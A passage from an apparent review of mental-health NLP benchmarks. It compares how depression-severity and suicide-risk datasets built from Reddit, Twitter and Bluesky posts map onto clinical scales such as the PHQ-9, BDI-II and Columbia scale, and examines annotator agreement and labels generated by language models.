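DepSign has longer posts and more qualified annotators. Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi (2022), in *Data set creation and empirical analysis for detecting signs of depression*, collected posts from Reddit forums on mental health, depression, loneliness, stress and anxiety. Two domain experts labeled 20,088 of them as not depressed, moderate or severe, with a kappa of 0.686. The dataset contains only the 16,632 posts on which the experts agreed, 63% of them moderate. Removing the other posts makes the labels more consistent but excludes many of the hardest cases, so a model's score on DepSign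 probably overstates how well it would do on an ordinary sample from the same forums.

The experts followed written rules that have little in common with any clinical scale. A post is labeled severe if it expresses more than one disorder or describes past suicide attempts. It is labeled moderate if the writer's mood falls and recovers, or if the writer doesn't feel fully immersed in anything or still has hope for life. A question about medication is labeled not depressed, although people who ask about antidepressants are probably more likely than most to be depressed.

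The examples that accompany these rules are hard to reconcile with them:

- **Not depressed:** The writer has spent years of holidays alone, mentions their own depression and is starting to lose hope.
- **Moderate:** The writer feels too tired to go on and has long wondered whether it would matter if they disappeared.
- **Severe:** The writer took antidepressants years ago, feels low again and dreads returning to work, but mentions no suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts.

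A clinician might well be most worried about the writer of the moderate example.

Less is known about DepSeverity, a dataset of 3,553 Reddit posts labelled minimum, mild, moderate or severe. *Early Identification of Depression Severity Levels on Reddit Using Ordinal Classification* (2022) introduced the dataset. Its abstract describes the levels as following Beck's inventory and the Depressive Disorder Annotation scheme, an earlier set of rules for marking symptoms in text. The paper cites Beck's original 1961 inventory, but the level names match the bands of the BDI-II. Chen couldn't obtain the annotation documents and infers that the annotators looked for the nine DSM-5 symptoms and that only the level names come from the BDI-II. Without those documents, nobody outside the project can tell what separates a mild post from a moderate one, or how often the annotators agreed.

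PRIMATE has no severity levels. Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Automate Follow-up Question Generation using Process Knowledge for Depression Triage*, wanted to help chatbots ask useful questions. Five crowdworkers read 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum for people seeking help with depression and marked, for each PHQ-9 question, whether the post already answered it. A "no" means that a chatbot should still ask, so adding up the nine marks to get a severity level uses them for a different purpose. The workers' agreement (kappa) was 0.67 at first and 0.85 after mental health professionals reviewed the labels and suggested improvements.

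### The levels beside clinical categories

The table sets each label beside the clinical category that comes closest to it. The score ranges for the BDI-II are the usual ones.

| Benchmark label | What it requires | Nearest clinical category |
|---|---|---|
| DEPTWEET non-depressed | Joy, a general remark about depression, or passing sadness or tiredness | PHQ-9 minimal, in spirit only: one tweet gives no score |
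| DEPTWEET mild | Hopelessness or disinterest that lasts for a while | PHQ-9 mild, loosely. No match in DSM-5, because one symptom can be enough |
| DEPTWEET moderate | Similar symptoms that interfere with home or work | DSM-5 moderate episode, in part: both consider impairment, but DEPTWEET has no symptom count or two-week period |
| DEPTWEET severe | Delusions, hallucinations, near-unconsciousness, or suicidal thoughts or behavior | No match. DSM-5 counts suicidal thoughts as one symptom and records psychotic features separately from severity |
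| DepSign not depressed | Brief irrelevant text, momentary feelings, a question about medication, or a request for help for a friend | No match. The writer may or may not be depressed |
| DepSign moderate | Mood that falls and recovers, not feeling immersed in anything, or hope for life | No match. None of these defines a moderate episode or band |
| DepSign severe | More than one disorder, or past suicide attempts | No match. Neither makes a current episode severe in DSM-5 |
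| DepSeverity minimum, mild, moderate, severe | Unknown | BDI-II bands, in name only |
| PRIMATE yes or no | Whether the post answers a PHQ-9 question | A PHQ-9 item, but without its score from 0 to 3 |
| eRisk minimal | Total of 0–9 | BDI-II minimal (0–13) |
| eRisk mild | Total of 10–18 | BDI-II minimal up to 13, mild from 14 |
| eRisk moderate | Total of 19–29 | BDI-II moderate (20–28), except that 19 is mild and 29 severe |
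| eRisk severe | Total of 30–63 | BDI-II severe (29–63) |
| DAIC-WOZ score bands | PHQ-8 total | The same PHQ-8 bands, but no DSM-5 diagnosis |

Better definitions would fix some of these mismatches. Others would remain, because a post usually lacks the information that a clinical category requires. Take this invented post:

> Haven't touched my guitar since the move. Cried in the parking lot again before my shift.

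A reader can find signs of low mood and lost interest, but the writer could have anywhere from two to nine symptoms of major depression. A clinician would also ask about the other seven, how long ago the move was, how work is going and what else might explain the symptoms. An annotator following DEPTWEET's definitions could reasonably choose "mild" based on the guitar alone, although two symptoms are too few for major depression and may not amount to any disorder.

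Interviewers ask about every symptom, while people who post online mention the few on their minds. Chen's models found about two of the nine symptoms per post in DepSign, even though some of its posts come from depression forums. When Chen tried requiring seven symptoms for "severe", no post labeled "severe" in DepSign or DepSeverity qualified.

Writers also rarely rule a symptom out. Chen's models marked a symptom "absent", rather than "unclear", in at most 0.54% of judgments. Asking them for evidence of absence as well as presence made almost no difference. In PRIMATE, about 90% of posts are labeled "no" for trouble concentrating, and about 90% for appetite problems. It's hard to believe that nine in ten people asking for help with depression concentrate well and eat normally, so most of these "no" labels probably mean that the writer didn't mention the symptom.

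*PHQ-9 Annotated Social Media Posts Dataset for Automated Depression Severity Assessment* records nine symptom indicators for each post, computes a "PHQ-9 score" and sorts the posts into the questionnaire's five severity bands. But a patient's PHQ-9 score depends on how many days each problem occurred in the last two weeks, which a single post almost never shows.

Annotators could be allowed to mark a text as having too little information to judge severity. DEPTWEET and DepSign didn't include this option, so their annotators had to choose a level even for unclear posts.

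### Stress posts with depression labels

A more basic problem with DepSeverity is that its posts come from Dreaddit, an older dataset for detecting stress, and were given new labels. After removing duplicates, Chen found all 3,530 remaining posts word for word in Dreaddit. Chen also recovered the forum each post came from, which DepSeverity leaves out. None of the ten forums is about depression. They cover post-traumatic stress, anxiety, stress, relationships, domestic violence, surviving abuse, homelessness (two forums), requests for assistance and food pantries.

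The posts could still come from depressed people, since abuse and homelessness can lead to depression. But the 56 severe posts in Chen's test set don't have the content that "severe" suggests. Only three mention self-harm, and 34 come from the anxiety and post-traumatic stress forums. The labels are also not entirely consistent, since one text appears twice, once as "minimum" and once as "severe".

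Chen then tested how well a simple classifier could predict the severity labels from the information that comes with Dreaddit, without symptom annotations. Chen trained the classifier on DepSeverity's training labels and measured its agreement with the test labels using quadratic weighted kappa.

| Information available to the classifier | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Forum | 0.196 |
| Dreaddit's stress label | 0.259 |
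| Forum, stress label, the writer's Reddit points, votes and number of comments | 0.333 |
| All of these, plus length, sentiment and counts of word types | 0.404 |

The last row includes features computed from the text, so it doesn't show that the text is irrelevant. The third row is more worrying, because only its stress label, assigned by people who read the posts, reflects what the writer wrote. Some of this agreement may be genuine, if people in certain forums are more depressed. Still, a kappa of 0.404 is about what two large language models achieved by counting depressive symptoms and applying fixed thresholds. A system can therefore do fairly well on DepSeverity without modeling depression. Any model trained on Dreaddit has also seen every test post, with a different label.

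### A second reading of the posts

Chen read about 100 posts from each Reddit dataset, without seeing the labels or any model's answers, to find out whether someone following clinical criteria would assign the same labels. Chen used a guide based on the BDI-II bands and the DSM-5 symptoms. Chen isn't a clinician but has worked with clinicians for over five years.

On DepSign, Chen's kappa with the original labels was 0.416, similar to the models' scores on the same posts. On DepSeverity it was 0.199, while the best model setup reached 0.485. Chen saw no depressive content in 13 of the 25 posts labeled severe. The models evidently learned a pattern in the DepSeverity labels that a reader using clinical criteria didn't use. It might be a habit of the original annotators, such as treating frightening events as severe depression. Chen's guide may also have differed from theirs, or the labels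 may contain many errors, and one reader's judgments aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

DepSign did better in this comparison, but Chen found that 1,502 of its posts, or 9%, contain a tag showing that someone had removed or deleted the text. Often little more than the title is left, and the median length of these posts is 11 words. They still have severity labels. Of these posts, 57% are labelled "not depressed" and the rest moderate or severe, while 25% of the other posts are labelled "not depressed". A model can gain accuracy by learning that very short posts are usually "not depressed", without learning anything about their writers.

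### Loss of interest in PRIMATE

PRIMATE's labels refer to individual symptoms, so a professional can check them one at a time. Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, did this for loss of interest or pleasure, one of the two core symptoms of depression. They suspected the labels because larger models did no better than a small one on this symptom.

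Sirts, who was training as a clinical psychologist, reread 170 posts and marked the passages that supported each decision. A post "mentioned" the symptom if it lacked the detail needed to judge the symptom's duration or intensity, and was "answerable" if the evidence was clear. For example, a post whose writer reports having no drive to do anything only mentions the symptom, because the writer may never have had much drive. If the writer used to enjoy hours of online videos and no longer does, the post is answerable because it describes a loss.

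Sirts reread posts from PRIMATE and confirmed few of the positive labels for loss of interest. Of the posts originally labeled "yes", 27% mentioned the symptom, and only 9% contained clear evidence of it, which Sirts labeled "answerable". Kappa between the old and new labels was 0.09 for "mentioned" and 0.03 for "answerable", barely better than chance. The original labels also missed 42% of the posts in which Sirts found the symptom. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing someone else.

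An example in Gupta and colleagues' paper suggests how this happened. The annotators marked a post as showing loss of interest and highlighted a passage about crying for no reason and everything feeling heavy. The passage is evidence of low mood, but the writer doesn't mention losing interest in anything. Milintsevich and colleagues found that many of the mistaken labels better fit "inner tension", a symptom on the MADRS that the PHQ-9 doesn't cover.

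The error rate across all of PRIMATE may be lower, because the 170 posts were ones where a model had disagreed with the original labels on at least one symptom, which makes labeling errors more likely. Only one new reader checked the posts, and loss of interest is hard to define. The results also don't show that PRIMATE's labels for sleep or suicidal thoughts are equally poor. Still, annotators can reach a kappa of 0.85 even when most of their "yes" labels for a core symptom are wrong, at least in a selected group of posts.

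### Labels that a program assigned

Expert readers are expensive, so some researchers label posts with software. The simplest method counts every post by someone who reports a diagnosis as a positive example. A classifier trained on such labels may learn something different from one trained on human labels. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) compared two human-labeled stress datasets, including Dreaddit, with two automatically labeled ones. Adding spelling and vocabulary features to a classifier that used writing style lowered its macro F1 by an average of 0.07 on the human-labeled datasets. On the automatically labeled ones, it improved performance on tweets and slightly reduced it on Reddit posts. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the contrast remained when Hassan compared only the two Twitter datasets.

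A language model can also label each post. Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, to label 9,988 posts from the social network Bluesky by whether the writers were disclosing mental health problems of their own, such as depression, anxiety or panic. These are yes-or-no labels, not severity levels, but the difficulty is the same. Two people with backgrounds in computing then labeled 250 of the posts independently and settled their disagreements.

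| | People: yes | People: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama: yes** | 42 | 110 |
| **Llama: no** | 1 | 97 |

Llama found nearly all the real disclosures but also wrongly accepted 110 other posts, including general discussion, advocacy, metaphors and remarks about other people. Its precision was 0.276, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.222. It answered yes for 60.8% of the posts, compared with 17.2% for the two human annotators. The annotators, neither of whom had clinical training, had a kappa of 0.595 with each other before they settled their differences, so the task was hard for them too.

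Suppose researchers use Llama's labels for these 250 posts to compare two new models. The first copies every Llama label, including all 111 mistakes, and gets an F1 of 1. The second matches the human labels every time. It labels 43 posts positive, and 42 of those are among Llama's 152 positives, so its recall is only 0.28 and its F1 is 0.43. The benchmark ranks the worse model first because a score against these labels measures agreement with Llama, which is how Chhetri and colleagues interpret their own scores. They add that Llama's broad definition of a mental health post may be easier for other models to reproduce than the stricter human one, which would make high scores easy to get.

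A model can also err in different directions on different tasks. When Chhetri and colleagues used Llama to label suicidal ideation, it missed 29 of the 65 posts that the human raters considered suicidal and wrongly flagged only two. Llama gave too many positive labels on the other task, so correcting for that would have made its suicidal ideation labels worse.

Model-made labels can be much better than this if the definition is narrow. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen3 model to label a dataset of Chinese posts by looking for explicit evidence: a diagnosis, a prescription, treatment, or a direct statement that the writer, or in some cases a family member, has the disorder. Three researchers checked 200 posts without seeing the model's answers. Against their majority vote, the model had 88% precision and 83% recall. The researchers also agreed with one another more than the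 Bluesky annotators had on mental health disclosures, with an average kappa of 0.747. Part of the improvement may come from the newer model, but this definition also leaves less to interpretation. Jin and colleagues point out that the check measures agreement with their definition, not diagnostic accuracy. A person can be depressed without mentioning a diagnosis, prescription or treatment online.

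## How do suicide risk labels compare with the Columbia scale?

Most suicide risk datasets cite the Columbia scale and take posts from the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch, which should make them easier to compare than depression datasets. But their designers changed the scale in different ways. A person who has thought of a suicide method but doesn't intend to use it gets the label "ideation" in one dataset and "behavior" in another. All the labels come from reading the posts, since nobody asked the writers the Columbia questions.

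### What the labels mean

The oldest scheme, from *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018), doesn't use the Columbia scale. Readers judged how much danger a person was in, so the labels are forecasts, while the Columbia scale records what a person has already thought and done. Readers chose "no risk" if they saw no evidence of risk, and "low risk" if some factors could suggest it but they didn't think there was much. They chose "moderate" if there could be a genuine risk of an attempt, and "severe" if there was a high risk of one in the near future.

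Two of the four experts in that study received only these definitions and an instruction to follow their training. The other two experts and all the crowdworkers received longer instructions that listed four groups of risk factors: thoughts (including feeling like a burden), feelings (such as hopelessness or agitation), logistics (such as talking about methods or having access to means) and context (such as earlier attempts or isolation).

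Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality*, describe a five-level scheme they first used in 2019. Three of the levels, ideation, behavior and attempt, take their names from the Columbia scale. Gaur and colleagues added "supportive" and "indicator" for people who write about suicide but don't seem suicidal. Supportive users are either mental health professionals or people who have been suicidal and now share what helped. Indicator users mention risk factors such as divorce, chronic illness or a death in the family, but only to sympathize with someone else. When psychiatrists later labeled individual posts, they disagreed so much about the indicator users that Gaur and colleagues dropped all 52, leaving 448 people.

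The IEEE BigData Cup, an annual competition, has used four of these names since 2024. Nguyen and Pham (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Suicide Detection on Social Media*, give the definitions from the first year:

- **Indicator:** nothing explicit about suicide
- **Ideation:** an explicit suicidal expression, but no plan
- **Behavior:** an explicit suicidal expression and a plan or self-harm
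- **Attempt:** an explicit mention of a past suicide attempt

The 2024 labels describe single posts. Since 2025, the Cup has applied the same four levels to people (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*), so definitions written for one post now have to cover a person's posting history. In 2026, entrants must also find the evidence for each level, including protective factors such as social support.

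Zheng, Tao and Zhou (2025), in *RSD-15K*, labeled another 14,613 posts from the collection used for the 2024 Cup. They kept the Cup's four label names but defined them in more detail. Attempt covers any mention of a previous attempt, even if the writer is no longer suicidal. Behavior covers preparation, planning and self-harm, including self-harm without intent to die. Ideation covers passive and active suicidal thoughts without concrete action, including thoughts of unrealistic or hypothetical methods. Indicator covers posts about other people's suicidal thoughts and posts whose writers deny any suicidal intent.

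For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected a dataset that uses the same four labels but again draws the boundaries between them differently. Kim, a psychiatrist, wrote the definitions and labeled all 516 posts. Indicator means no clear sign that the writer is at risk. Ideation means passive suicidal thoughts or significant distress, such as hopelessness. Behavior means active suicidal thoughts together with signs such as considering a method, having access to means, or seeking help as a last resort. Attempt includes past and imminent attempts, but also a written note, a goodbye or an immediate plan to act.

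*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of crises, including domestic violence and child abuse. It labels suicidal ideation as passive or active and tags each as ongoing or past. Ideation is passive if the writer expresses a wish to die without a plan, preparation or clear intent, and active if the writer mentions intent, a method or preparation. The benchmark has a separate label for non-suicidal self-injury but none for suicide attempts.

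Patil and colleagues turned the six questions of the Columbia screener into levels 1 to 6, with 0 for posts unrelated to suicide. For example, a post is at level 3 if it suggests a yes to question 3, about a method, but not to any later question.

The table shows who assigned the labels and how well they agreed. Like ordinary kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss's kappa correct for chance agreement, but they also work with more than two raters.

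| Dataset | What gets a label | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shing and colleagues | A person, based on r/SuicideWatch posts | 4 experts for 245 people; crowdworkers for 865 | Alpha 0.812 for experts, 0.554 for crowdworkers |
| Gaur and colleagues | A person; later also each post | 4 psychiatrists | For people, 0.79 between pairs and 0.69 for the whole group; for posts, 0.76 for the whole group |
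| IEEE Cup, 2024 | A post | 4 computing researchers for 500 posts | Fleiss's kappa 0.79 in the original annotation |
| IEEE Cup, 2026 | A person | Trained researchers for 237 people | Fleiss's kappa 0.84 |
| RSD-15K | A post; the latest one sets the person's label | 3 annotators with knowledge of psychology | Fleiss's kappa 0.72 on the 30% of posts that all three labeled |
| CRADLE Bench | A post, which can have several labels | 4 mental health professionals for 1,020 posts | In the last of three trial rounds, kappa 0.92 for ongoing passive ideation and 1.00 for ongoing active ideation |
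| Krishnan and colleagues | A post | 1 psychiatrist for 516 posts; 2 more for 20 of them | Quadratic weighted kappa 0.94 to 0.96 on the 20 posts |
| Patil and colleagues | A post | Psychologists and trained C-SSRS assessors for 1,200 posts | Kappa 0.82 |

### The labels beside the scale

The next table shows which label a post would get if it clearly fitted one category of the Columbia scale and the annotator followed the written definitions. It leaves out the scheme of Shing and colleagues because that scheme's labels are forecasts, which can't be matched with the scale item by item.

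| Columbia scale | Gaur and colleagues | IEEE Cup | RSD-15K | CRADLE Bench | Krishnan and colleagues | Patil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to record: the writer is worried about a friend | Supportive or indicator | Indicator | Indicator | No crisis | Indicator | 0 |
| Ideation 1: wish to be dead | Ideation | Ideation | Ideation | Passive | Ideation | 1 |
| Ideation 2: active thoughts, no method | Ideation | Ideation | Ideation | Passive | Unclear | 2 |
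| Ideation 3: a method, no intent | Ideation | Ideation | Ideation | Passive or active | Behavior | 3 |
| Ideation 4: some intent, no specific plan | Ideation | Ideation | Ideation | Active | Behavior | 4 |
| Ideation 5: a plan and intent | Ideation | Behavior | Behavior | Active | Behavior, or attempt if immediate | 5 |
| Behavior: writing a suicide note | Behavior | Behavior | Behavior | Active | Attempt | 6 |
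| Behavior: actual attempt | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt | Active | Attempt | 6 |
| Self-injury with no wish to die | Unclear | Behavior | Behavior | Self-harm | Unclear | Not counted |

The Columbia scale has no equivalent of "supportive" or "indicator". Someone who has never been suicidal answers no to every question. The meaning of "indicator" changes between datasets. Gaur and colleagues require the post to mention a risk factor, while the Cup requires only that it contain nothing explicit about suicide. Read literally, the Cup's definition excludes a post about a friend's suicide attempt, but no other level fits that post either. Nguyen and Pham avoided this problem by having their model check whether writers expressed their own suicidal thoughts.

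The Columbia scale counts even a detailed plan as ideation until the person acts on it, whereas the Cup counts a plan as behavior. The Cup's behavior level can therefore include someone who has made a plan but taken no step toward it. It can also include a suicidal person who has injured themselves without wanting to die. The Columbia scale counts neither case as suicidal behavior. RSD-15K's definition is also ambiguous because it includes planning but requires something beyond words, so an annotator could reasonably label a plan that exists only in the writer's head as either ideation or behavior.

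Byun and colleagues state that their passive label corresponds to levels 1 to 3 of the Columbia scale and their active label to levels 4 and 5. But the scale classes levels 2 and 3 as active ideation. The mapping also conflicts with their own definition of the active label, which covers ideation that mentions a method. Level 3 involves thoughts of a method, so a person at that level meets the definition of active even though the mapping labels them passive.

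Differences between the dataset's labels and the Columbia scale affect which answers count as errors. Byun and colleagues discuss a post by an 18-year-old who has lost their home and is unsure whether to go through with suicide, held back by love for a partner. The experts labeled the post passive because the writer mentioned no method or plan. GPT-5 labeled it active, which Byun and colleagues present as a mistake. On the Columbia scale, though, considering suicide without a method in mind is level 2, which is active. GPT-5's label was therefore arguably right under the scale they cite, even though it was wrong under the dataset's rules.

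Krishnan and colleagues place some signs of suicide risk at a higher level than the Columbia scale does. They label considering a method as behavior, while the scale counts it as ideation. They also count writing a suicide note as an attempt, while Posner and colleagues classify it as a preparatory act. Their ideation level includes hopelessness and emotional exhaustion, which the scale doesn't count as ideation unless the person also wishes to be dead. Active suicidal thoughts without a method fall between their definition of ideation, which mentions passive thoughts, and their definition of behavior, which requires some further sign of risk.

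The levels used by Patil and colleagues closely match the wording of the Columbia screener, but they combine ideation and behavior, which the screener keeps separate. *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, a study of a Korean questionnaire, scores ideation from 0 to 5 by the highest-numbered question answered yes and records behavior separately. On Patil and colleagues' single scale from 0 to 6, someone who once prepared for an attempt but has no suicidal thoughts now ranks above someone who has a plan and intends to carry it out. They also call level 6 an actual attempt, although the screener's sixth question includes preparation.

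The screener asks whether any suicidal behavior took place in the past three months, but the prompt that Patil and colleagues gave their models left this out. One of their example posts is by someone who attempted suicide the year before, wants to die now and asks other users about methods. Three models rated it 6, while the other two found no current preparation and rated it 4 and 5. Nothing in the prompt favors either reading.

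Datasets that label people also need a rule for someone whose posts change over time. Suppose a person writes in March that they are going to kill themselves, and in June that they have decided to live. Shing and colleagues told annotators never to lower a level because of a later post, so this person's label stays at severe risk. Zheng and colleagues use the label of the latest post, which would be "indicator" if the person denies any suicidal intent in June. The full Columbia interview records both the worst ideation in a person's lifetime and ideation in the past month, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

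### Why the designers changed the scale

People who have recovered often describe their worst moments to help someone else, and a system that looks for suicidal language will flag them. Gaur and colleagues give the example of a writer who used to struggle with suicidal tendencies but no longer does. They argue that the Columbia scale would classify this person under suicidal ideation, even though the person is offering support. In an interview, the scale's time periods would show that the person had ideation in the past but none in the past month. A single label doesn't include time periods, so the "supportive" label helps separate people who have recovered from people with current ideation.

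The Cup's designers dropped the "supportive" level because they were labeling people's own posts, and they believed that Gaur and colleagues had labeled comments on other people's posts. The Cup therefore has no suitable level for someone who writes a post to encourage others.

Krishnan and colleagues wanted each level to correspond to what a clinician would do, and they call a label "a proxy for the intensity of response it warrants". For ideation, a clinician would usually talk with the person, make a safety plan and arrange outpatient follow-up. They argue that someone who is considering a method or has access to means needs prompt evaluation and help with limiting that access. They treat their attempt level as a psychiatric emergency.

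This aim is sensible and helps explain why Krishnan and colleagues chose levels that are closer to the screener's risk bands than to the scale's categories. On the screener, considering a method without intending to act puts a person in the moderate band, and writing a suicide note within the past three months puts them in the high band. The match isn't exact, because intent without a plan is also high on the screener but only "behavior" for Krishnan and colleagues. The main problem is the names of the levels, since a reader who sees "behavior" will assume that the person has done something.

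CRADLE Bench can be defended in a similar way. Byun and colleagues wanted to identify crises that call for professional intervention, and they tagged crises as ongoing or past because treatment often depends on whether a crisis is current. They separated passive from active ideation between levels 3 and 4 of the Columbia scale, which is also where the screener's high-risk band begins for ideation in the past month. That boundary may be useful for dividing people by urgency, but "without intent" and "with intent" would describe the two groups better than "passive" and "active".

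Shing and colleagues did not use the Columbia scale because they wanted categories that both crowdworkers and experts could apply, so they adapted definitions written for laypeople in an earlier study. Zheng and colleagues added detail to the Cup's definitions to make annotators more consistent. Patil and colleagues wanted answers that followed a clinical instrument and were easy to score, and a single number from 0 to 6 let them calculate average errors and weighted kappa.

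### Two writers

Two invented posts show how far the labels can diverge. The first writer has active thoughts and a method in mind, but no intent:

> I keep thinking about killing myself. I even know how I'd do it. I'm not going to, I could never do that to my kids. I just want the thoughts to stop.

The second attempted suicide long ago and is now well:

> Nine years ago I tried to end my life. I got treatment, and I haven't had a suicidal thought in years. If you're where I was, please tell someone tonight. It got better for me.

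| Scheme | First writer | Second writer |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia scale | Ideation level 3 | No ideation in the past month; an actual attempt in the past |
| Shing and colleagues | Probably moderate | Low or none |
| Gaur and colleagues | Ideation | Supportive, possibly attempt |
| IEEE Cup | Ideation | Attempt |
| RSD-15K | Ideation | Attempt |
| CRADLE Bench | Passive or active, ongoing | Active, past |
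| Krishnan and colleagues | Behavior | Indicator or attempt |
| Patil and colleagues | 3 | 6 |

Most of the schemes give the first writer, the easier case, a label in the middle of their range, and they differ mainly in what they call it. But a researcher counting people who show suicidal "behavior" would include this writer in one dataset and exclude them from three others. Annotators using the Cup's definitions might also disagree, because some might treat knowing a method as having a plan. The Columbia scale distinguishes the two, but the Cup's short definitions don't mention methods.

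The second writer's label could be anywhere from the lowest in a scheme to the highest. RSD-15K's definition explicitly counts a past attempt whatever the writer's present state, and the Cup's also requires only a past attempt. Under Krishnan and colleagues' definitions, the writer could fit either "indicator", which includes supportive language directed at others, or "attempt", which includes past attempts, although most of their examples of attempts are recent or imminent. Gaur and colleagues probably intended "supportive" for this kind of person, but they also describe their "attempt" group as users with past experience of an attempt.

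The order of the levels makes this more serious. In the Cup and RSD-15K, the second writer ranks above a person who has a plan to die this week, because that person is only at the behavior level. On the line from 0 to 6, they are at 6 and 5 respectively. A moderator who answered posts in order of severity would reach the person in immediate danger after the one who has been well for years.

Nguyen and Pham ran into this problem when they used a language model to label extra posts for the 2024 Cup. The model kept assigning "attempt" to writers who had attempted suicide and since moved on. Nguyen and Pham considered this a mistake, so they added a second prompt that removed the "attempt" label if the writer had moved on. These posts typically became "ideation", because the first prompt counted past suicidal thoughts as well as current ones. The change lowers the writer's rank, but "ideation"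 is still an odd label for someone who hasn't thought about suicide in years. Removing the "attempt" label also departs from the Cup's written definition, so it's hard to say whether doing so would make a model more or less accurate.

The second writer's case also shows why it's risky to combine datasets just because they share level names. Suppose a developer trains a model on RSD-15K and tests it on the posts collected by Krishnan and colleagues. If the model has learned to label a past attempt as "attempt" and the reference label is "indicator", the model is off by three levels, the largest possible error, even though it applied its training definition correctly.

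The Columbia scale can describe both writers without ranking them. Its screener sorts answers into risk bands, and both writers would be in the moderate band if the first writer's thoughts were from the past month. But a clinician who reads the answers can still see that the first writer has current thoughts of suicide and the second has only a past attempt. Most of these datasets keep only one label per post, so their users can't recover that difference.

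### What agreement among annotators can't show

Annotators can agree with each other while following a definition that doesn't match the Columbia scale. Suppose one team labels the second writer's post using RSD-15K's definitions and everyone chooses "attempt", while another team uses the definitions from Gaur and colleagues and everyone chooses "supportive". Agreement within each team is perfect, but the two labels mean very different things. The Columbia scale would record a past attempt and no current suicidal thoughts, and neither label records both.

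In CRADLE Bench, two annotators agreed almost perfectly on ongoing passive and active ideation, but the "passive" label includes two levels that are active on the Columbia scale. If both annotators follow the same guideline, they will depart from the scale in the same ways, so these departures won't lower their agreement.

The study by Shing and colleagues shows how much instructions can affect experts' risk ratings. Each pair of experts agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.837 for the two given long instructions and 0.768 for the two given short ones, and the four also agreed fairly well as a group. But of the 58 people whom the long-instruction pair's combined judgment placed at low risk, the short-instruction pair's placed 37 at moderate or severe risk. Shing and colleagues were right that experts could rate these posts reliably, but that isn't enough to determine where the line between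 low and moderate risk belongs.

The crowdworkers agreed less than the experts did and tended to choose higher levels. Compared with the experts' combined judgment, they overrated 26 of the 50 low-risk people and 51 of the 115 at moderate risk. Shing and colleagues note that this may be the better kind of error if someone will review every flagged person. Overrating matters more when researchers use the labels to train or test a model, because the model then learns to overrate risk too, or is scored as correct when it does. Krishnan and colleagues note that the dataset for CLPsych 2019, a well-known competition based on this study, has crowdsourced labels for 621 people and expert labels for only 245.

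Training annotators also raises agreement. For RSD-15K, annotators practiced on 100 expert-labeled posts until they matched at least 95% of the expert labels. During the main task, they set aside posts they were unsure about for a joint decision at the end of the day. Zheng and colleagues credit these steps in part for the kappa of 0.72, so the figure partly reflects how well annotators learned the designers' boundaries between labels. Annotators who had only the written definitions, and no help with difficult posts, would probably agree less.

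Krishnan and colleagues skipped training because they wanted to know whether psychiatrists who hadn't helped write the definitions would understand them in the same way, and practice with Kim would have hidden any differences. Each pair of psychiatrists disagreed on only two or three of the 20 posts, and never by more than one level. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If it had the same mix as the full dataset, only about two of the 20 posts would be at the ideation level, so it provides little evidence about the difficult boundary between ideation and behavior. Quadratic weighting also gives little weight to disagreements between neighboring levels. Krishnan and colleagues conclude only that other clinicians can follow the definitions, and point out that the other 496 labels depend on one person.

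Agreement is even less informative for rare labels. In the last trial round for CRADLE Bench, kappa was 0.00 for past active ideation and −0.02 for past passive ideation, because almost none of the 60 posts had either label. Gwet's AC1 was 0.98 and 0.97 for the same labels. AC1 is more stable when a label is rare, but here it mostly reflects the annotators' agreement on the many posts without past ideation. Neither figure measures how well they would agree about someone like the second writer. After this round, only one annotator labeled each post, so disagreement could no longer be measured.

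Agreement can also improve when the hardest cases are removed. Gaur and colleagues removed the indicator users, who mention serious risk factors without saying that they are suicidal. Agreement on individual posts then ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 across the six pairs of psychiatrists. Indicator users are common on support forums, though, and a system in real use would have to decide how to handle them.

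To test the labels directly, trained assessors could fill in the Columbia scale for a sample of posts, marking anything the text doesn't reveal as unknown, and researchers could check whether the labels follow from the answers. This would show whether a labeling scheme matches the scale as applied to text, but not as applied to people. That would require the writers' own answers to the Columbia questions, which none of these datasets includes.

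### How CRADLE Bench corrected its labels

Mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed when only one person labels each post, so Byun and colleagues had a psychologist review 131 of the 600 test posts. They chose these posts because the human labels differed from the answers of two models, GPT and Claude. The psychologist decided whether to keep or change each label.

This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it can favor the two models. An annotator's mistake went to the reviewer if the models gave a different answer, but if the models made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed in the test set.

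Suppose the original labels contain 40 mistakes. Both models answer 20 of these posts correctly and repeat the annotator's mistake on the other 20. The reviewer sees and corrects only the first 20, so each model gains 20 correct answers, or 3.3 percentage points. If the reviewer had checked all 600 posts, each model would also have lost 20 answers that had wrongly counted as correct, and its score would not have changed. Under the partial review, a third model that answered the second 20 posts correctly would be marked wrong on all of them.

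If the reviewer sees only posts on which both models disagree with the human label, the review can raise the number of posts that either model gets exactly right but can't lower it. Other models' counts could rise or fall. Byun and colleagues then compared GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet with 13 other models on this test set, so even a small advantage could affect the ranking. They also used the votes of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to label about 4,000 training posts, and models trained on those posts may share some of this advantage.

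The size of the effect depends on how many labels the psychologist changed. The psychologist clearly didn't always adopt the models' answers, because the paper discusses several posts on which both models still differ from the experts. Reviewing a random sample of the other 469 posts, without showing the reviewer any model's answers, would reveal how many shared mistakes remain.

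## How well do models reproduce depression severity labels given to posts?

Researchers can test whether a model gives a post the same severity label as the annotators did, even if that label doesn't match a clinical scale. Models have been much better at recognizing depressed posts than at grading their severity.

### Early comparisons

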